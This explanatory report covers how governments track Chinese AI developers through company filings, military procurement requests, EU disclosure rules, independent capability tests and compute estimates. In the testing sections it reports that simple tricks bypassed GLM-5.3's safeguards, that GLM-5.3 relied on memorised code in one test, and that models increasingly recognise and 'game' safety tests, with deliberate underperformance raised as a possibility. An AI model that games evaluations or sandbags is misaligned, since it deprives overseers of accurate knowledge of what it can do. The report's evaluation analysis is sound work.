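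Z.ai's balance sheet also shows that by the end of June the company had prepaid 1.24 billion yuan for "computing service fee and others", up from 116 million six months earlier. It owed its computing suppliers another 1.43 billion, about twice as much as in December. Z.ai is probably reserving capacity for something large, and it did tell investors that it was training its next base model. But some of the capacity may be for customers, whose use of its platform had grown more than fortyfold since January.

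A conflict-of-interest rule has led MiniMax to disclose its plans more directly. Alibaba owns about 11 per cent of MiniMax, so the exchange requires MiniMax to publish a yearly cap on what it buys from Alibaba's cloud business. In August, MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) raised the caps from $115 million to $300 million for 2026 and from $125 million to $400 million for 2027. MiniMax spent $10 million on Alibaba's cloud services in 2024 and $76 million in 2025.

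To justify the higher cap, MiniMax said it had raised new money in July and planned to spend about $1.6 billion of it on infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. It calculated that this would add $92.6 million a month. Its research spending averaged about $49 million a month in the first half of 2026, so the plan would almost triple it. The cap is only an upper limit for a single supplier, and plans change. Still, any foreign government could learn in August 2026 roughly how much a Chinese developer hoped to spend on research through the end of 2027.

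The two companies' accounts are less helpful for locating the chips they use. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and rents from suppliers in China and Singapore, so a search for MiniMax's own training data centres would find none. Z.ai also rents most of its computing. In January 2025 the United States put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms. Z.ai told investors that this had done no material harm, because it had not relied on any item covered by American export rules. That could be true even if its cloud suppliers run Nvidia chips, since a company that rents computing power is buying a service rather than chips.

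Claims about Chinese chips need equally careful reading. According to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), in March Z.ai considered its efficiency on domestic chips comparable to that on the world's best. By August it claimed only that the cost of coding work on domestic chips was comparable to that on "mainstream imported GPUs", and it named the memory of domestic chips as the main constraint. It also reported a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, but the cluster is for inference (running finished models for users), so it is not evidence that Z.ai can train its best models without foreign chips.

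The prospectus was most revealing about Z.ai's customers, but that information soon went out of date. It named five clients but described the biggest customers without naming them. ChinaTalk worked out from one description that the second-largest in 2025 was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of the state-owned China Telecom. Telecoms firms and other public-sector clients supplied 43 per cent of the revenue from models that Z.ai installed on customers' own machines. These installations brought in 85 per cent of all revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 13.5 per cent a year later, because sales over the internet had grown so fast. An analyst still relying on the prospectus would greatly overestimate how much Z.ai depends on installing systems for the state.

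Lawyers write the lists of risks, and most entries are standard. Both of Z.ai's lists include dependence on outside suppliers of computing, which fits its accounts. Changes between lists can be more informative. Z.ai described Chinese regulation of AI as extensive before its stock market listing, and as "increasingly stringent" in August. The new wording might be a translator's choice, but it is worth checking against what regulators were doing.

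A company's headline loss can be very misleading. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but only $251 million after adjustments. Most of the difference was a non-cash change in the book value of investors' preferred shares.

### Linking companies to military demand

Companies rarely advertise their military customers, but armies have to tell suppliers what they want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the relevant documents, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They concentrated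 on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, and left most robotics and satellites for later studies.

The PLA asked for AI in every domain of warfare. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for help finding ships and submarines, making and detecting deepfakes, or predicting unrest from news and social media. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons. Probasco and colleagues think the army published such specific requests partly to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. But many requests excluded companies less than three years old.

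Some requests specified DeepSeek's models by name, and others specified chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. The DeepSeek requests show that the military wanted the company's models, but not that the company helped. The models are open-weight, so a contractor could install one at an army base without telling DeepSeek. To connect a company with the army, analysts need award notices, which name the winning bidder, or evidence that the company provided staff or support.

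The study can't establish how far the PLA has adopted AI. The requests are unclassified, so the most sensitive work is missing, and a request doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system. CSET did not count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study doesn't show which uses matter most to the PLA. A single request can give very early warning because it comes before the contract, but CSET published its analysis 14 months after the last document in it.

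### Disclosure as the price of market access

Governments can also make disclosure a condition of selling in their market. China does this with its model registry, which lists a few foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding Western example. Its rules for general-purpose models cover any provider that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based.

Providers must prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, on request. This must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Their providers must notify the Commission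 within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it, so a notification could arrive before a model's release, which is very rare among the sources in this section. Providers of these models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Most of this information stays confidential. The public gets a summary of the training data, and companies that build on a model get some technical details. The rest goes to the AI Office and, on request, to national regulators. These bodies have no general permission to share it with intelligence agencies, let alone the US government.

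The Act also requires the least information from some of the Chinese firms that matter most. Providers of free, open-weight models below the threshold don't have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative, and must provide little more than a copyright policy and the data summary. Z.ai told investors that its GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP before any later training, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users, but only if it knows enough about them.

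These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives providers a recognised way to comply. None has publicly confirmed notifying the Commission of a model, but notifications are confidential, so this is weak evidence that none has done so.

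An earlier case suggests that some companies may refuse to comply. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Other firms would lose more business by refusing. MiniMax earned 61 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, and a company in that position would probably rather file papers than stop selling in Europe.

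### Reading in Chinese

Official translations and company announcements in English cover only a small part of the record. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) guessed that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts able to study Chinese science and technology from Chinese-language sources. They compared this with about 100,000 Chinese specialists who follow foreign science and technology, in a system that has existed since 1956, works from open sources and reports to policymakers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese figure counts the whole workforce of a national information service. Hannas and Chang had also both worked on this subject at the CIA and were arguing for a new centre, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Even if they overstated it by a factor of ten, the gap would still be very large.

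Machine translation has made the reading much less work since then, as CSET's 9,000 documents show, but governments still need people who know the language and the subject. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a translator has to decide whether a company's "AI safety" team is worried about dangerous models or about leaks. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found from hundreds of documents that the usual Chinese term for AGI generally means broadly capable AI, which need not resemble or match human intelligence. Readers who see "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore credit Beijing with a more specific ambition than it has stated.

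For the same study, Hannas and colleagues built a prototype "watchboard", a database of people, institutions and indicators for following Chinese AI continuously. They admitted that they might have missed something "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". At the time, High-Flyer was assembling its chips in Hangzhou, a provincial capital.

The number of readers a government needs depends mainly on how many firms it follows. If ten firms released models as often as Z.ai, there would be about 65 releases a year to read about, in addition to company accounts. One specialist for each firm and a few more for procurement and company accounts, perhaps 15 people, seems a reasonable minimum. They would need to stay in the job for years, because much of the skill lies in noticing what has changed since the last document.

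### If the record closes

China has already closed parts of its public record. In 2023 it restricted foreign access to several academic and company databases, reportedly in part because American think tanks had used such sources to write about military technology. The army's requests in the CSET study are no longer online. Beijing may also limit foreign access to the country's best models, according to reports.

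If Chinese companies disclosed less, the damage to monitoring would depend on what they withheld. If they kept their weights private but still sold access over the internet, foreigners could test the models but not inspect or alter the weights. If they also stopped publishing technical reports, outsiders would lose their best evidence about training methods and much of what they use to estimate computing power. A ban on foreign use would be worse still, because governments would have to judge the best Chinese models from second-hand accounts.

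Companies have reasons to resist this. Foreign developers bring them revenue and prestige, and Z.ai told investors that open release gives it feedback from real tasks, which it needs to improve its models. Any company that wanted to keep its Hong Kong listing would also still have to follow the disclosure rules there. Beijing could override these interests, but doing so would do some harm to firms it wants to succeed.

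Governments can cheaply guard against documents disappearing by saving every paper, advertisement, tender and filing on the day it appears, along with the weights of open models. CSET saved copies of the military documents that are now missing, so it can still answer questions about them, but other researchers can't check its work unless they saved copies too.

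## Testing the models that foreign companies release

A government that distrusts a company's test scores can often run its own tests and may get very different results. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its technical report put the model roughly level with American models that were about two months old. The US testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

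### How to run the tests

The tester first needs access to the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions and could not substitute a different model. A model with closed weights is harder to test fairly because the tester has to send its questions to the developer or a hosting company, and secret questions may not stay secret.

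A very large model is easy to set up slightly wrongly, which would make it look weaker than it is. To guard against this, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests.

The tester needs questions whose answers the model can't have seen in training. Models learn from internet text, which includes many published tests. CAISI therefore built PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Hidden checks measure how much of the new version works.

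Even an unpublished test can overstate a model's skill if it uses material the model has memorised. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without being good at finding flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, and cutting off a model's internet access doesn't prevent this.

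The model also needs adequate tools and enough time. Many tests now require it to work as an agent, so CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and a fixed token limit of 500,000 for each software bug and a million for each hacking puzzle. It counted the tokens a model wrote in full and gave less weight to those it read. Small details can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

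The tester then puts domestic models with known release dates through the same tests. CAISI used versions of the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off, because a tester can't find out whether a model is able to write an attack if it refuses to try. Finally, the tester should report the uncertainty. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench and V4 Pro scored 43.8, each with an error of about 5 points, so the test can't show which model is better.

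### What the American and British tests found

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, eight months after the company's R1 model startled Washington. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better in nearly every category and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks.

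That percentage is relative. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 66.7 per cent and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 54.8 per cent, a difference of 12 points. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 73.5 to 40 on one set of hacking puzzles, but by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". That fairly describes the hacking results but not the knowledge results.

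CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, five weeks after its release. It called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores were slightly better than that description suggests. K2 Thinking equalled V3.1 on the hacking puzzles, but it scored 50.5 to V3.1's 36.7 on a second hacking test and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

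The evaluation of V4 Pro came out on 1 May 2026, a week after the model, and put the lag at about eight months. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table shows some scores from both evaluations, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
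| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 | not tested |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week later, before the weights were due to be released. The two institutes asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models gained the full ability to run their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

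The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. That one success probably matters more to defenders than the average, because a real attacker can try ten times. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

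K3's overall hacking score was less certain than those of other models because it came from a single benchmark. Scores on that benchmark also seem to depend on how the test is set up, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the K3 assessment but 21.4 per cent in CAISI's report two weeks earlier.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, so outsiders could not run the model themselves until then. On 17 September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier, and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's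 safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. However, other testers also found a large improvement. Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Britain's institute has since found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

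Public testing has become much faster. DeepSeek's R1 waited eight months for a CAISI evaluation, while V4 Pro and K3 each waited a week.

### How test scores become months

Analysts can't simply average the scores, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from the marking of human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

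P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when a is 1 and 88 per cent when a is 2. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which a is 1 for every task. This predicts results well, but it lets a badly designed task count as much as a good one.

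CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Analysts convert a foreign model's ability into a lag in months by finding when American models first reached the same level. Suppose the best American model has an ability of 3.0 in January, and the highest American ability rises by 0.1 a month. A Chinese firm then releases a model in November with an ability of 3.2. American models reached that level in March, so the Chinese model is eight months behind. If the estimate of its ability could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the matching month could fall anywhere from January to May, and the lag could be anywhere from six to ten months.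 The error in months is the error in ability divided by the monthly growth, which here is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

The lag in months depends on how fast the American frontier is rising as well as on the gap in ability. By November the frontier in this example is at 4.0, 0.8 ahead of the Chinese model. If it had been rising by 0.2 a month, that gap would equal a lag of only four months. The lag can therefore shrink because American progress has sped up, even if Chinese firms are no closer in ability.

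The statistical error in V4 Pro's score is small by this standard. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of 28 points for V4 Pro equals about half a month of progress at that rate. But the margin doesn't include uncertainty about which tests to use or whether one number can describe a model's ability. Most of the disagreement about the lag comes from those two questions.

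### Disputes over the eight-month figure

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the test when it published the V4 Pro results. Secrecy is useful because developers could train on a published test, but private tests may favour American companies. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) warns that OpenAI had access to one well-known private mathematics test, and that the questions in ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI used, have been exposed to some extent through the services on which companies run closed models. Both problems would exaggerate the American lead. CAISI could answer much of this criticism by letting an allied institute rerun its private tests.

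The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. V4 Pro looks about level with the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek reported, and well behind on several it did not report. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests before seeing the results. That rules out picking tests because V4 Pro scored badly on them, but the original list could still favour one side.

CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in its results table, so one test with a very large gap may have supplied a fifth of the overall score. Two months later, CAISI based its estimate for GLM-5.2 on 15 benchmarks, none of which covered abstract reasoning. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have almost the same scores on most of the tests they share, yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model from December 2025 and V4 Pro with one from August of that year. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking, which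 explains some of the difference, but the change of tests may have contributed as much as Chinese progress to the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six.

CAISI's cost comparisons are weaker than its comparisons of ability. In 2025 it found that American models cost around 35 per cent less to run than DeepSeek's, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's conditions on price and ability. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, so it is weak evidence of what difficult work costs. These weaknesses don't affect the eight-month figure, because CAISI doesn't use price to calculate ability.

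Readers may reasonably suspect CAISI of favouring American companies, because the head of its parent department announced that American AI dominates. But it later reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper and that a Chinese company had probably made the best open-weight model in the world, which makes such bias less likely.

### Why other testers find a smaller gap

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the average lag for the year so far at four months. These figures don't directly compare China with the United States, but nearly all the best open models are Chinese. Ihle and colleagues got much the same results from mid-2024 onwards when they looked only at Chinese open models.

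The difference between public and private tests explains much of the disagreement. Ihle and colleagues collected about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark they set target scores, usually every 5 per cent, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each target. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The researchers suspect that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to remove the answers from their training data.

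The newsletter Interconnects takes a similar view. It presumes that the leading Chinese firms focus slightly more on benchmarks than American firms do, because they want to appear close behind, but it calls it naive to think this explains all their success. Distillation from American models could also raise scores on familiar tasks more than on new ones.

Private tests may also exaggerate the gap when the models are poorly hosted. Many testers protect their questions by renting open models from hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and some of those companies run the models slightly badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain its eight-month figure.

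The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into time. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, which it compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so at OpenAI's pace the same gap would represent about twice the lag that Epoch reported.

Some testers choose new benchmarks for each period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then catch up, roughly twice as fast in each round. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The last result agrees with CAISI's. But Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5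 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on the same tests, so the tests evidently don't measure something that users care about.

Developers' own tests give the most flattering picture. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between China and the US at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The size of such a gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 to 6 points on the science and mathematics tests in the table above, where both models scored close to full marks, and by 39 points on the hacking puzzles.

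CAISI's figures deserve more weight than the public leaderboards because CAISI used private tests and checked its own hosting. The best single estimate of the lag in general ability in mid-2026 was probably six to eight months, but it could easily be off by two months in either direction. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag since then.

### The lag for different skills

A single lag is less useful than separate figures for each skill. Hacking shows this well, because several organisations have measured it.

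| Tester | Model | What it tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 |

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at "The Last Ones", the same simulated network it used for K3. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack, then stalled. The institute can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, the institute's internal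 tests showed a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It is slightly longer than the five months between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3.

Hacking involves very different abilities. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding software flaws. On CAISI's test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Software companies should take the first result seriously because many more people can now find their bugs, though the second suggests that fewer of those people could have used GLM-5.2 to exploit the bugs without further expertise.

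The gap may be even smaller in ordinary software work. An independent ranking of difficult programming projects placed GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee concluded in a joint report that the United States could no longer assume it was safely six months ahead in hacking. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. That comparison implies a lag of about five months, which is hardly different from six, but the abilities arriving after the delay had become more dangerous. Legislators would do better to ask which abilities open models will have in six months than whether the lag is five months or seven.

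Tests can't directly show how long China will take to match the newest American models. They measure only the age of the American models that China has already matched. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February, but the British institute said in July that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump that American models had made in April.

### What testing misses

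Outside testers can examine only the models a company releases, and developers sometimes hold finished models back for months. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model, assuming that training ended in mid-February.

These delays can distort the lag in either direction. Suppose an American company holds a finished model for four months and a Chinese company holds one for a month. If the Chinese model comes out six months after the American one, the Chinese company finished training nine months after the American company did. If the Chinese company holds its model longer, the real gap is less than six months. A government can ask its own companies about their unreleased models, but it has to learn about foreign ones by other means.

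A test result can also go out of date within weeks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and by mid-August there was a model built on the same base that was much better at hacking. Anyone else who has the weights can train the model further too. The House committee says that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, so its tests of what the model refuses to do apply only when those safeguards are in place.

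Better tools can bring out abilities that a standard test misses. The British institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adjust its methods to get the best from each one. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might spend months on such adjustments, and low prices make this easier. A full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. V4 Pro is much weaker, but repeated attempts can make up for some of the difference.

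Models have also started to notice when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since a model can't solve a hard problem just by knowing that it is being tested. But it could deliberately underperform, so testers should read a model's reasoning as well as its answers, particularly when it fails at something it has done before.

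## Estimating a company's computing power

Tests show what a company's released models can do, but its chips limit what it can build next and how many people can use it. Chips are also easier to track than ideas, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that there are few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Few developers can afford many chips. In testimony to the House's China committee, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

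### Training runs, owned chips and rented chips

News reports often confuse the size of a training run with the number of chips a company has. A run's size is the total work done, measured in FLOP, while a stock of chips has a speed, measured in FLOP per second. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. At a third of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days.

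A company can train the same models on rented chips as on its own, so counting only the chips it owns can be very misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A Chinese analyst who counted only Anthropic's own chips would conclude that it could not train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) introduced separate estimates of the chips that five leading developers use.

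In China, it can be hard to find out who even owns the chips. Financing filings described in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) indicate that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a company that distributes drones. The supplier of those servers was itself part of a business that sells alcohol over the internet. Moonshot disputes the filings.

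### Checking DeepSeek's claim about V3

Analysts can test a company's account of a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and learning from it takes about four more. DeepSeek reported that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

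6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, or about 10 billion seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives about 327 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak. That is normal for a large run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high, so the implied speed is well within what the hardware can do.

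The check would have exposed a large understatement of chip hours. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 hours, each chip would have needed to perform about 1,800 trillion FLOP per second, over 90 per cent of even the 8-bit peak. But the check would not have revealed a false claim if DeepSeek had understated both the training tokens and the hours by the same proportion. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the other two figures.

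The $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 covers only chip rental for the reported hours. It excludes earlier research, any failed runs, salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. The run, which took about 57 days, shows that DeepSeek had at least 2,048 such chips, but not how many more it had. It is consistent with Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips, but equally consistent with a much smaller number.

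### The same check on a 2026 model

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, 18 billion active parameters and roughly 30 trillion tokens, imply 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as V3's total. Without a figure for chip-hours, an analyst has to work backwards from the FLOP total. At V3's speed per chip, the run would need about 2.75 million H800 hours, or less than two weeks on 10,000 chips.

Z.ai could easily have paid for this. Its accounts imply that it spent at least $245 million on research costs other than pay in the first half of 2026. If it spent all of that on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could have kept about 28,000 of them running day and night, and GLM-5.3-Flash would have used about 2 per cent of those hours. At $3 an hour, it could have run about 19,000. This estimate is rough, since some of the money surely went on other things and serving customers takes more chips, but it gives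 a useful upper limit. A single 90-day run on 28,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, over twenty times as much as V3 needed.

The type of chip matters too, because Huawei's chips are slower and have less mature software. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Among notable developers, only Z.ai had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

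The formula also leaves out more of the computing used in training than it used to. It covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts, and they rarely publish how many tokens this takes. GLM-5.2 and the much stronger GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the formula would give the same estimate for both.

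### How many chips China has

A country's total computing power puts a rough limit on what all its developers can do together. Epoch AI takes the leading chip designers' sales from company accounts and analysts' estimates, then divides the chips among owners. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit precision. It also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

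Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that put China's share of the computing power produced since 2022 at about 10 per cent. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included smuggled and rented chips and estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Anyone who quotes China's share should therefore say which chips it includes.

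| Source of chips | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
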